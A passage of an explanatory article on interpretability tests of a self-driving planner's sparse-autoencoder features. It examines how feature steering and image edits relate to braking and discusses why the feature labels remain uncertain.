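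Raising feature 137 makes the car brake, even though the feature belongs to a cluster that the researchers call high-speed straight driving. It may represent something that matters mainly at high speed, such as a reason to slow down. Such mismatches are common. Across 270 features, whether a feature tends to be active when the planner brakes predicted the direction of the effect of raising it only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For curvature, the figure was 40%.

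The researchers also checked whether the effects of the edits matched those of steering. If turning a light red activates a feature, raising that feature by hand should make the car brake. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the sizes of the two effects was 0.17, so one explains about 3% of the variance in the other. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to an edit do not reliably produce braking. A planner may combine many features to detect a reason to stop, in which case changing any one of them would have little effect.

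Steering a feature only where it is most active can also lead to a misleading name. For example, a policy might have one code for the side of passing and another for whether side and speed "match". Switching the match code slows down a fast pass on the left, so the code appears to control speed, but the same switch speeds up a slow pass on the right. Only testing both cases shows that the code doesn't stand for speed. The researchers also raised features but never lowered them, so their results don't show whether the planner's braking depends on a feature.

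All these tests evaluated only planned trajectories, because the planner never drove a car, even in simulation. Gao and colleagues' junction tests showed how differently a planner can perform when it has to continue from the positions it has reached itself.

Gagvani and colleagues used the SAE features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 proposals, which reduced the average position error by 3.44%. The same correction reduced the error by 2.74% when it used the original query, and by 2.86% when it used a new encoder trained for the task from random weights. Most of the benefit was therefore available without the SAE. The SAE calculates its features from the query, so it cannot add information, but it may make some of that information easier to use.

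The edits and the steering together are stronger evidence than a set of pictures, because they show that changing the image can change a feature and that changing the feature can change the plan. They still do not establish what the feature represents. A feature that responds to a red light and causes braking could represent "red light", "junction ahead" or simply "stop", since stop signs and pedestrians in the road are also reasons to brake. To tell these apart, researchers would need edits such as a red light that applies only to another lane, or a fallen tree across an empty road.
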